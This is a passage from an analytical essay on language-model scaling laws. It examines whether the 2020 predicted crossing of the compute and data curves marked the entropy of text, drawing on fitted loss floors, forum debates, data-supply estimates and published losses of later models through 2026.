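*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) still states that E corresponds to the entropy of natural text, although it lists the refit alongside the original constants.

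### Nearly the same curve, very different floors

Comparing the two curves below shows why Henighan and colleagues could not find a floor for language. The first, 2.57 × C^−0.048, is their fit to GPT-3's training runs and has no floor. The second, 1.0 + 1.57 × C^−0.09, is made up for comparison and has a floor of 1 nat.

| Computation (PF-days) | Curve without a floor | Curve with a floor of 1.0 | Difference |
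|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.301 | 2.276 | −1.1% |
| 100 | 2.060 | 2.037 | −1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.845 | 1.843 | −0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.652 | 1.685 | +2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.324 | 1.453 | +9.7% |

Between 1 and 1,000 PF-days, the curves differ by at most about 1.2%. Raising the second curve by 0.0135 nats brings them within 0.014 nats of each other over that range, which is less than the 0.02 nats by which two otherwise identical runs can differ. At the 3,640 PF-days used to train GPT-3, the original curves are still only 1% apart, and they would differ clearly only with hundreds of times more compute.

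Such data can still rule out some floors. A curve with a floor of 1.5 nats that matches the first curve at 1 and 1,000 PF-days falls 3% below it in between, a difference that careful measurements could detect. Measurements in this range therefore constrain the floor's upper limit much more tightly than its lower limit.

The exponent is almost twice as large with a floor of 1.0. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found a difference of about the same size in six models from Pythia, an open family trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. Including a constant also cut the squared error almost tenfold, which is clear evidence for a constant in these models but does not determine its value. Subtracting the floor and checking whether the result is a straight line does not help much either, because the check needs a very accurate floor, and the floor usually comes from the same fit.

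The choice of formula can affect the fitted floor more than the noise does. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, then fitted two formulas to the results. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 1.03% and a floor of 0.219, while the Farseer formula, whose exponents change with model size, had an average error of 0.82% and a floor of less than a millionth. According to the Farseer fit, a model with 2.27 billion parameters and unlimited data would reach a loss of about 0.20, which is below the floor in the Chinchilla fit.

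Luo and colleagues then trained three models with a larger budget. The best had a loss of 0.254. The Farseer fit predicted all three losses to within about 1%, while the Chinchilla fit's predictions were 1.7% to 3.5% too high. This suggests that 0.219 is too high for a floor, or that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape for code, but it does not show that the floor is zero.

Luo and colleagues defend a floor near zero by arguing that almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a finite collection. The next token is then fixed, so the entropy of the collection approaches zero as context grows. This holds for text that a model can memorize but not for new text, because a programmer who writes an unfamiliar passage can still continue it in several ways. Luo and colleagues measured their losses on private code that they had checked for overlap with the training set, so the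 argument should not apply to those losses.

### What else does a fitted constant contain?

Henighan and colleagues also found a floor where the entropy is known to be zero. They trained models on automatically generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and similar subjects, and computed the loss only on the answers. Each problem determines its answer, so a perfect solver would have no loss. On problems harder than those in training, the fits still had floors of 0.28 nats per token in the trend with model size and 0.14 in the trend with compute. A setting that limits the size of the parameters may have distorted the trend with compute. Even so, a model can level off at a loss that reflects what its training did not teach. The same could happen with language whenever the test text differs from the training text.

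*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar surprise with autoencoders, networks that compress a signal and then reconstruct it. The signals came from inside language models. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected the loss to have no floor, but their fits were much worse without one. They suspect this is because the signals mix parts with different amounts of structure. On random noise, the loss fell with autoencoder size N only as N^−0.04, compared with about N^−0.26 on signals from the smallest GPT-2 model.

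If part of the loss falls as N^−0.04, making the model ten times larger reduces that part by only 9%. Over the range of a normal experiment, that part is hard to distinguish from a constant. If language contains patterns that models learn this slowly, such as rare facts, the fitted floor would include loss that much larger models could still remove.

The design of the model can have the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers of varying width, all with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens. Fitting the Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 2.80 nats per token, but this floor is for an infinitely wide model that still has two layers and a 100-token context. One could not detect these limits from the exponent for model size, 0.365, because it was close to the 0.347 that the paper found for DeepMind's much deeper models.

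Even for a perfect predictor, the floor depends on context length. On De Giuli's fitted curve for OLMo 2 and web text, increasing the context from 1,000 to 10,000 characters lowers the loss by 0.028 bits per character, or about 0.08 nats per token at WebText2's average token length. This is two-thirds of the difference between DeepMind's original constant and the refitted one. Averaging the loss over a whole window, including the first tokens, also raises the floor.

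A model may be unable to predict a name in a news report, for example, because the page that introduced it lies outside the context window. Majumdar argues that the floor reflects missing information of this kind. If so, the floor depends on the input the predictor is given, and "the entropy of language" is not fully defined until that input is specified.

Web text also contains material that few people would call language. If ordinary text has a floor of 1.8 nats per token, and 1% of the tokens belong to random strings with a floor of 10.8, the mixture has a floor of 1.89. Duplicates lower the floor. If 5% of the test tokens belong to copies of training text that a large model has memorized and predicts with almost no loss, the floor falls from 1.8 to 1.71. Each change is about as large as the gaps that readers treated as informative when they compared 1.69, 1.7 and Shannon's bounds.

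A model's confidence in its predictions is not enough to determine the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a model's loss equals the average uncertainty of its predictions if the model is calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time. But a calibrated model's loss can still be far above the entropy. For example, a model that always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, regardless of context, is perfectly calibrated but has such a loss.

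If averaging several models' predictions gives a lower loss than the typical model has alone, at least that much of the typical model's loss was reducible. This comparison can't distinguish mistakes that all the models share from entropy.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat the floor as uncertain. They tested 77 public models and 98 small character-level ones on web pages from August 2026, recent enough to make overlap with the public models' training text less likely. Their main fits use a floor of 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), and they repeated the fits with floors from 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte (0.38 to 0.48 bits).

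The whole range lies below both Shannon's 0.6 and the 0.57 at the crossing. It does not refute the conjecture, because the pages are not from WebText2 and the range depends on fitted curves. But if the range also applied to WebText2, between 16% and 34% of the loss at the crossing would still be reducible.

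## What did readers conclude about how far scaling could go?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues published the predicted crossing. GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and anyone who compared the two papers could see that it was already near the point where the curves meet. How near depends on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Published crossing | Crossing from the appendix formulas |
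|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (PF-days) | 3,640 | 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^4 |
| Parameters | 1.75 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Training tokens | 3.0 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.73 | 1.7 | 1.67 |

GPT-3's loss in the table comes from the trend fitted to its training runs. It is 0.03 nats above the loss at the published crossing, only slightly more than the 0.02 nats by which two otherwise identical runs can differ. If the loss at the crossing was the entropy of text, GPT-3 had almost nothing left to learn from text. However, the model size at the crossing was still almost six times GPT-3's.

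Kaplan and colleagues corrected their computation figures for batch size, so GPT-3's figure is not quite comparable with theirs. GPT-3's batches of 3.2 million tokens were about a fifth of the critical size at its loss, so its comparable figure is about 3,000 PF-days, which puts it slightly further from the limit. However, the trend fitted to GPT-3's own runs meets the data curve at about 5,700 PF-days, only 1.6 times the computation OpenAI actually used for GPT-3.

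### First reactions to GPT-3

The first reactions were mostly about what GPT-3 could do. Within days of its release, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who worked on language processing, called it "just a bigger GPT-2" and found its benchmark results unimpressive. In the comments, though, nostalgebraist described the trend in loss as remarkably smooth and predictable all the way to 175 billion parameters. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, was far more impressed, and stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that such a huge increase in size had not run into the diminishing returns many people expected.

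Readers agreed that the loss was still on trend. They could infer little about the crossing from this, because on the fitted curves GPT-3 was still about 6% above the lowest loss possible with its training text. A model at that distance should have been on trend whether or not a limit lay just ahead.

The crossing became a practical question in July 2020, when a post on the forum LessWrong argued that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times as large within months. The post estimated that GPT-3's computation cost $5 million and compared this with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and equipment. At the post's price of about $1,000 per PF-day, $1 billion would buy a million PF-days, but a project would reach the predicted crossing after spending about $10 million. If the crossing was a real limit, nearly all of the billion would be wasted,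 so the post listed the breakdown of the scaling laws first among possible obstacles.

### Three readings of the crossing

One commenter thought GPT-3 was already almost at the theoretical limit, comparing its 3,600 PF-days with the predicted 10,000. The commenter credited the argument to nostalgebraist's blog and an accompanying notebook, and added that a much larger GPT was surely possible, but that the availability of data would limit it before computing power did.

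This conclusion came closest to the view that prevailed two years later, but the crossing did not support it. By the appendix formulas, the model at the crossing would be trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3 was. The token count was low because of the 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data, not because text was scarce.

The post's author suspected that the limit came from the experimental setup. Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models on passages of 1,024 tokens, so perhaps the models were exhausting the information in passages of that length, not "the information content of language itself". If so, longer context windows might allow further progress. The author admitted being uneasy that nobody else seemed to have noticed the problem.

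Another reader pointed to an appendix of the 2020 paper that complicates this idea. A model with a window of 8 tokens predicts the first 8 tokens of a passage better than a model with the same number of parameters and a window of 1,024, because the model with the longer window has to use part of its capacity for distant text. Later tokens are still easier to predict than early ones when a model has the preceding text as input, but the model needs enough parameters to benefit from that text.

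A longer window lowers the entropy that a predictor faces, so the objection was a sound criticism of treating 1.7 nats as the entropy of language in general. It explains the crossing less well. A longer window should lower both the compute curve and the data curve, and if it lowers both by the same percentage, they still cross at the same amount of computation, but at a lower loss. To remove the contradiction, longer windows would have to change the slopes of the curves, and the later corrections to the budget rule did not depend on longer windows.

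Gwern replied that the crossing was very vague and only weakly suggested a switch to a slower trend, for one model design and one dataset, between about 10^4 and 10^6 PF-days of compute. GPT-3 was still on the original curve, so Gwern expected the switch to come late in that range, and thought GPT-3's doubled context window of 2,048 tokens had probably delayed it further. Even after the switch, scaling could still be worth the money.

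The range was reasonable, because small changes to the constants move the crossing a long way. But no model had yet gone past the early end of the range, so the fact that models were still on trend was only weak evidence for a late switch. Gwern's distinction between a slower trend and the end of useful scaling was more valuable, since the data curve keeps falling after the crossing.

Gwern also questioned why Kaplan and colleagues found it so odd that a model might overfit without training on any data twice. They treated each new token as fresh evidence, but web text is full of near-copies and boilerplate even after cleaning. A training run over 300 billion such tokens may therefore contain far less independent evidence than a run over 300 billion tokens of text without that repetition.

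The forecast of enormous projects within months was wrong. Nine months after the post, its author called it "shrill" and said that persuading people with large budgets had been much harder than expected. By March 2022, DeepMind had trained Gopher with about 5,800 PF-days and Chinchilla with about 6,800, each less than twice GPT-3's total. The study that overturned the 2020 budget rule therefore used models that had not reached the published crossing point.

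### nostalgebraist's forecast of a switch to data

In late 2020, after Henighan and colleagues had proposed that the compute curve would bend towards the data curve, nostalgebraist wrote a long explanation for other readers. It compared training to mining, with the dataset as the quarry and larger models as better extractors. On this account, once a model has extracted nearly everything from its dataset, further improvement requires more data.

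On this account, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3 were still poor at extracting information from their training text, and developers were right to use most additional computation to make models larger. The full GPT-3 was close to the data curve, so beyond that point developers would spend less of each additional dollar on model size and more on text. nostalgebraist said explicitly that none of this refuted the idea that scaling works.

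The second part of the forecast was more pessimistic. If the account was right, scaling on text alone would not remain productive much past GPT-3, because there was not enough text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, about 238 billion of them distinct. The whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained 410 billion tokens, and for ordinary purposes this could be treated as all the text there was. A noticeably smarter GPT-4 would also have to learn from images or other kinds of data.

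The first prediction was right in direction, but under the 2022 rule, developers should have been training on more text since well before GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

The second prediction failed, mainly because it underestimated how much text was available. Chinchilla was trained on text alone, using almost six times as many tokens as GPT-3's 238 billion distinct tokens. It predicted text better than the much larger Gopher. Trinity Large, the open model from 2026, was trained on 17 trillion tokens.

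### How much text did readers think there was?

The figure of 410 billion tokens was the size of Common Crawl after OpenAI filtered it for quality. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, another forum essay from the same period, also drew on the GPT-3 paper but used a different figure for the archive, a little under a trillion words, or somewhat more than a trillion tokens.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected GPT-3's test results to larger models, which required estimating how much computation and text those models would need. It interpreted the crossing, at about 10^12 parameters, as the point where models would learn fully from text the first time they saw it and would overfit if they saw it again. For models beyond that point, it counted the computation for a single pass through the text, or 6 × N × D operations. This method underestimates the computation needed for smaller models.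 For GPT-3's loss, it implied only about a sixth of the computation that OpenAI had used. The essay's explanation was that a model of GPT-3's size needs several passes to benefit fully from its text.

This calculation used the joint formula for model size and data, not the separate compute curve, so the contradiction did not arise. The idea that models need several passes over their training text below 10^12 parameters and only one above it is harder to defend, because experiments in 2022 and 2024 found the same near-equal split between size and text in far smaller models trained with little or no repetition.

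The essay then looked for text beyond Common Crawl:

- Judging by Wikipedia, adding other languages would only double the total.
- Google's search index was over 100 petabytes and Common Crawl only some petabytes, so the index might contain 10 to 100 times as many words.
- Google had scanned more than 40 million books. At 90,000 words each, these would hold about 4 trillion words of high quality.
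- Speech on YouTube might add about a trillion words.

It concluded that developers could probably go at least ten times beyond Common Crawl if the economic interest was strong enough. The July post on larger projects had also estimated that a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would need 10 trillion tokens, and that books alone could supply them. That calculation assumed the text needed grows as the square root of computation, which is close to the 2022 rule. But it started from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, which is too few for GPT-3's computation under the later rule. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger run would need about 32 trillion tokens.

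These estimates affected the forecasts more than the position of the crossing did. For each amount of text, the next table gives the lowest possible loss according to the 2020 data curve and the loss due to limited text in the refitted Chinchilla formula. All values are calculated from the published fits.

| Distinct tokens | Where the figure comes from | Lowest loss, 2020 data curve | Loss above the floor from limited text, refitted formula |
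|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | Tokens processed in training GPT-3 | 1.64 | 0.132 |
| 410 billion | Filtered Common Crawl | 1.59 | 0.118 |
| 1 trillion | Common Crawl in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* | 1.46 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | Ten times Common Crawl | 1.17 | 0.037 |

If only 410 billion tokens had been available, even an infinitely large model could have improved on the minimum loss for GPT-3's training text by just 0.05 nats, and nostalgebraist's pessimism would have been justified. With 10 trillion tokens, the 2020 curve predicts a possible improvement of 0.47 nats. The refitted formula predicts only about 0.10, because it adds a floor that the 2020 curve lacks. Readers in 2020 who accepted the data curve but expected plenty of text should therefore have been much more optimistic than the later fit justifies.

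Some researchers outside these forums also thought that text was running out. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that there was not enough training data and that GPT-3 had already used almost all of the internet. *Scaling Hypothesis*, a newsletter essay that summarizes his view, answers that OpenAI's run had covered only 0.44 of Common Crawl. More than half of even the filtered archive remained unused. Chollet's objection was independent of the crossing that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed.

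### Could better data change the curve?

People who replied to nostalgebraist looked for ways around a shortage of data. Gwern suggested active learning, in which the model helps select the data it learns from. For example, developers could first run a small model on all of Common Crawl and discard the passages it predicted too easily. A large model would then train on the rest and, with luck, learn more per token.

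nostalgebraist thought this would help only under two conditions. The large model must already learn nearly everything from a first reading, and there must be more text than it has time to read. Video met the second condition because there is so much of it and most frames resemble the ones before. Text, on the figures then in use, did not. A developer with a budget for 300 billion tokens and a supply of 410 billion could discard only 110 billion before having to repeat some of the rest.

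A different reader raised another problem with choosing text by difficulty. The passages a model finds hardest to predict include random strings, which no amount of training makes predictable. The reader proposed choosing passages by how quickly a smaller model had improved on them when its average loss was about the same as the large model's current loss. This test would exclude noise, because its loss stays high throughout training, and would favor passages with patterns that the large model can learn at that stage.

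Another participant asked how much the slope of the data curve depended on the dataset's contents. GPT-3 kept failing a simple question about compass directions, perhaps because web pages seldom explain such things. A model that could detect its own weaknesses and search for relevant passages might learn the idea from far less text than one trained on passages chosen at random. Someone later reported that a newer version of GPT-3 answered the question correctly, but OpenAI had changed more than the amount of text by then, so this did not test whether a lack of relevant text had caused the failure.

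Readers also disagreed about what counts as more data. nostalgebraist argued that a general web crawl covers many subjects without anyone planning it, whereas a large dataset from one source, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly helps with that source's own subject. Gwern disagreed, because GitHub also holds bug reports, long arguments between users and even banned books, and understanding these requires knowledge of the world.

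Kaplan and colleagues measured the 2020 data curve on random subsets of a single corpus, so it predicts the gain from more text of the same kind and cannot settle how far scaling could go. A billion tokens of code or court records may lower the loss on web pages by more or less than the curve predicts. Once developers exhaust one source and turn to others, the loss depends on the kind of text they add as well as on D, the number of tokens.

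### Is the data curve the entropy of text?

Several readers equated approaching the data curve with approaching the entropy of text. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's explanation, Gwern compared larger models to an ideal learner, which draws the best possible conclusions from its evidence, and warned that little is left to learn near "the intrinsic entropy".

In reply, one reader objected that these are different limits, because an ideal learner with a finite sample still makes errors it would avoid with unlimited data. The reader asked whether the data curve was supposed to represent the entropy and, if so, why anyone should trust it as an estimate.

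The objection is correct, and it also applies to the original conjecture. If web pages mention a small town once in every trillion tokens, a sample of 300 billion tokens may not mention it at all. A model trained on such a sample could not predict the town's river or mayor, however large the model is. These facts raise the lowest loss achievable with that sample, but they are not part of the entropy of text, because a reader who knew the town could predict them.

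GPT-3's closeness to the data curve meant, at most, that the model had learned most of what it could from its 300 billion training tokens. Such a model could still improve with more text, unlike one whose loss had reached the entropy of text.

nostalgebraist's recommendation to spend more on data therefore depended on the distinction, and the quarry analogy kept the two limits apart better than much of the discussion that followed.

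The crossing no longer figured in the case for scaling that nostalgebraist described in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. In that account, enthusiasts held that increasing computation and data together would keep lowering the loss, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text, where only noise remained. The 2020 conjecture had put that end point at about three times GPT-3's computation, but the enthusiasts' case did not include an estimate of how far away it was.

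### The limit after Chinchilla

The Chinchilla results of March 2022 moved attention from model size to the supply of text. In a widely read essay that summer, nostalgebraist argued that data had become the main constraint on language models and that developers might soon run short of it.

DeepMind's published constants imply that an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss 0.251 nats above the floor, compared with 0.247 for Chinchilla. By that estimate, no increase in size could have made up for the missing text. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses the comparison, with 0.132 nats for the infinite model and 0.157 for Chinchilla, so size could have compensated for more of the missing text than readers in 2022 believed.

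A reader of the essay asked whether the new laws showed where the old ones would have broken down. nostalgebraist answered that following the old law had kept developers from seeing its error. Under that law, developers were supposed to increase text very slowly, so they trained one model after another on about 300 billion tokens and varied only the size. The law was fairly accurate for comparing such models but wrong about what would happen with much more text, which developers who followed it never tried. If this explanation is right, the smooth trend up to GPT-3 and Gopher was poor evidence about how far scaling could go, both for those who expected it to continue and for those who expected it to stop at the crossing.

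nostalgebraist added that people had come to use "scaling" to mean larger models only because the 2020 paper made size seem decisive in practice. Data had always been one of the quantities in the laws. If developers could find enough of it, progress might look much as the enthusiasts had imagined, with smaller models than they had expected.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's 2022 review, declared two years after GPT-3 that "the curves have not bent". Hoffmann and colleagues had just reported slightly smaller returns at their larger budgets, though still far from a halt. The review also predicted that parameter counts would stop growing and that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest "dense" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Trinity Large fits the general shift, since it is not dense and was trained on more than 50 times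 as much text as GPT-3.

Estimates of the supply of text were still rough. One reader proposed transcribing YouTube and put its length at 200 billion minutes, but nostalgebraist calculated about 24 billion, based on 15 years of uploads at 50 hours of video per minute. Continuous speech at 150 words a minute would yield 3.5 trillion words, but much of YouTube contains no speech.

The essay had also assumed that training on the same text several times would hardly help, which would make the supply of new text a hard limit. Readers challenged this, and nostalgebraist agreed that it was one of the weakest parts of the argument. Some studies had found that repetition harmed large models, but in those experiments repeated passages replaced new ones, so the models also saw less distinct text. nostalgebraist wanted someone to rerun the Chinchilla experiment with several passes over the data, and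 could not predict even the direction of the result.

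## What happened when training passed the predicted point?

Developers passed 10^4 PF-days in the early 2020s. Google's PaLM used about three times that amount in 2022, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 44 times that amount in 2024. Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI training, estimated the table's figure for GPT-4, and the other rows are based on numbers the developers disclosed. For Kimi K2 and Trinity Large, the number of operations is calculated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters.

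| Model | Year | Parameters (active on each token) | Training tokens | Operations | PF-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion (all) | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 240,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 440,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 35,000 |
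| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 15,000 |

The leading closed models of 2026 may not have gone much further past the predicted point. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and many far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure is about 1.2 million PF-days, over a hundred times the predicted limit.

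It is harder to say when models passed a trillion parameters, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves to dense models. The largest dense model in the table, PaLM, has about half the predicted number. Two open models have more than a trillion parameters in total. Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, uses about 3% of its parameters on any token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

Outsiders can only guess at the size of closed models. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, estimated it by quizzing models on obscure facts, on the theory that models with more parameters can store more of them. His estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who re-ran Li's code, found that it raised negative scores to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had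 wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They took the sixfold difference as a sign that the method was unreliable, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

### Forecasts made from below the crossing

A levelling-off would be hard to detect from the loss alone. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that increasing training compute from 1.8 × 10^24 operations, the amount at the recalculated crossing, to 10^26 lowers the loss by 3%, from 1.95 to 1.88 nats. The 2020 compute curve predicts an 18% fall for the same increase. Under the later formula, then, the loss should barely change beyond the crossing, whether or not there is a special limit at that point. A better test is whether a curve fitted to smaller runs still predicts the loss of larger ones.

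OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. Its GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes fitting

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to the final losses of smaller models that it had trained in the same way. Here b is negative and c is the floor. None of the smaller runs used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of its partial results, and GPT-4's final loss came out very close to it.

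If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the largest of those small runs used about 24 PF-days. A curve fitted entirely below the predicted crossing therefore still held at 24 times as much computation as the crossing, which is good evidence against a sudden break in between. It is weaker evidence about a floor. OpenAI did not publish the value of c, so outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-4's loss was still reducible.

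The forecast also concerned code, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff saying they like this test because they know the code is not on the public internet, so a model can't have memorized it. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, or about 0.07 to 116 PF-days. It fitted parabolas to find the best model size for each budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had. The best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is the number of operations. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 operations gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model of almost exactly that size. Meta also extrapolated the loss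 on the correct answers to a set of school science questions over four orders of magnitude of computation, and its resulting forecast of the model's score was only slightly too low.

Under the 2020 rule, the same computation would have gone to a model with about 10 trillion parameters, trained on only 550 billion tokens. The 2020 curves conflict for that model, since the compute curve predicts a loss of 1.44 nats and the data curve allows nothing below 1.55. Llama 3 passed the predicted amount of computation without this conflict because Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the data curve allows losses down to 1.13 nats.

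### Open models on both sides of the crossing

Closed labs rarely publish losses on ordinary text, but anyone can measure the loss of an open model. The 77 public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested include Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, whose training compute ranges from below 10^4 PF-days to above it. Alibaba trained the series on up to 18 trillion tokens, and the compute figures in the next table are based on the assumption that every model was trained on all 18 trillion.

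| Qwen2.5 model | Computation (PF-days) | Loss on new web text (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 600 | 0.81 |
| 1.5B | 1,900 | 0.71 |
| 3B | 3,900 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 9,500 | 0.64 |
| 14B | 18,000 | 0.61 |
| 32B | 41,000 | 0.60 |

The losses are for 96 web pages from August 2026, almost two years after Alibaba released the models. They come from a test of whether small corrections to a model's probabilities would improve its score. The paper lists each improvement both in bits and as a percentage of the original loss, and dividing the first by the second gives the loss. Rounding leaves an error of up to about 0.015 in the last two rows, so the change in loss from 14B to 32B is uncertain. The change from 7B to 14B is larger than the error, and the 7B model is just below the predicted limit while the 14B model is well above it.

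Loss is falling more slowly, as it would above any floor. In the paper's fit for Qwen2.5, which assumes a floor of 0.46 bits per byte, a model ten times as large has about 40% less reducible loss. For the other public model families in the main fits, the reduction ranges from 36% to 51%. The Qwen2.5 numbers show nothing unusual at 10^4 PF-days.

These models have not clearly beaten the conjectured entropy, however. The loss at the crossing is about 0.57 bits per character on WebText2, and the 32B model scored 0.60 on the new pages. This comparison is better than most because the test covered about 4,500 bytes of each page, close to the length of the passages that Kaplan and colleagues used. But the new pages come from the web in general, while WebText2 contains pages that Reddit users linked to before 2020. Extending the Qwen2.5 fit gives a loss of 0.57 at roughly 70 to 80 billion parameters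 and lower losses beyond that, though the fit depends on the assumed floor.

The base version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters in total, scored 0.638 bits per byte on FineWeb-Edu with 512 bytes of context. FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of web pages selected for educational content, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated a floor of 0.593 for it. If that floor is right, only 7% of Kimi K2's loss on the collection was reducible. Averaging the predictions of the paper's own character-level models, which have 170 million parameters, gave a loss still about 0.4 bits above the floor.

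This is the closest any published result comes to showing a trillion-parameter model near the entropy of its test text. I would not put much weight on it as support for the 2020 conjecture, and neither does the paper, which lists uncertainty about the irreducible loss as its most important limitation. An irreducible loss of 0.55 would almost double the reducible share, to 14%. The context was also only about an eighth as long as the 2020 passages, which raises the irreducible loss. FineWeb-Edu had been public for a year before Moonshot released Kimi K2, so Moonshot may have trained the model on some of the test pages.

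### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In November 2026, OpenAI released the cross-entropy losses of a series of its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure, which he calls log-perplexity, to set shared safety limits. Twelve days later Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent curve for Claude. Both companies' figures describe models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the reinforcement learning that turns it into an assistant. The two companies disagree about how well the measure tracks ability.

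The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
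| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two columns of losses are on different scales, so only the change within each column is informative. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that tokenizers and test data affect such scores. Anthropic's 0.225 therefore does not mean that its model predicts text three times as well as OpenAI's, and neither column can be compared with the 1.7 nats of 2020. From the first row to the last, the loss fell by 26% at OpenAI and 28% at Anthropic.

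Thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. At the end of 2025, someone could have argued from these figures that the loss had levelled off beyond the crossing, as Kaplan and colleagues expected in 2020.

The loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened, with the loss falling from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 for the unreleased model in November. So the entropy of the test text did not hold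 the loss up in 2024 and 2025.

Engineering problems at OpenAI may be enough to explain the flat stretch and the drop. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw did not claim to know this, but thought any other explanation should have to be more convincing. If gw is right, the flat stretch and the drop reflect these problems more than any property of text.

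The early part of the series may also be distorted, because GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer and OpenAI may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens cover 5% more characters on average, a model that predicts each character as well as before will have a 5% higher loss per token, or about 0.045 more at GPT-4's level. That increase could hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the graph might be an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Thezvi doubts that an artifact explains the drop. Anthropic's separate measurements also fall faster in 2026, which makes that explanation even less likely.

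Testing a compute curve requires plotting loss against computation, which neither company did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data as evidence for the title's claim but wanted the same graph with training operations on the horizontal axis. The series show that the loss kept falling over time, but not how much of the fall came from larger runs.

### What changed besides scale

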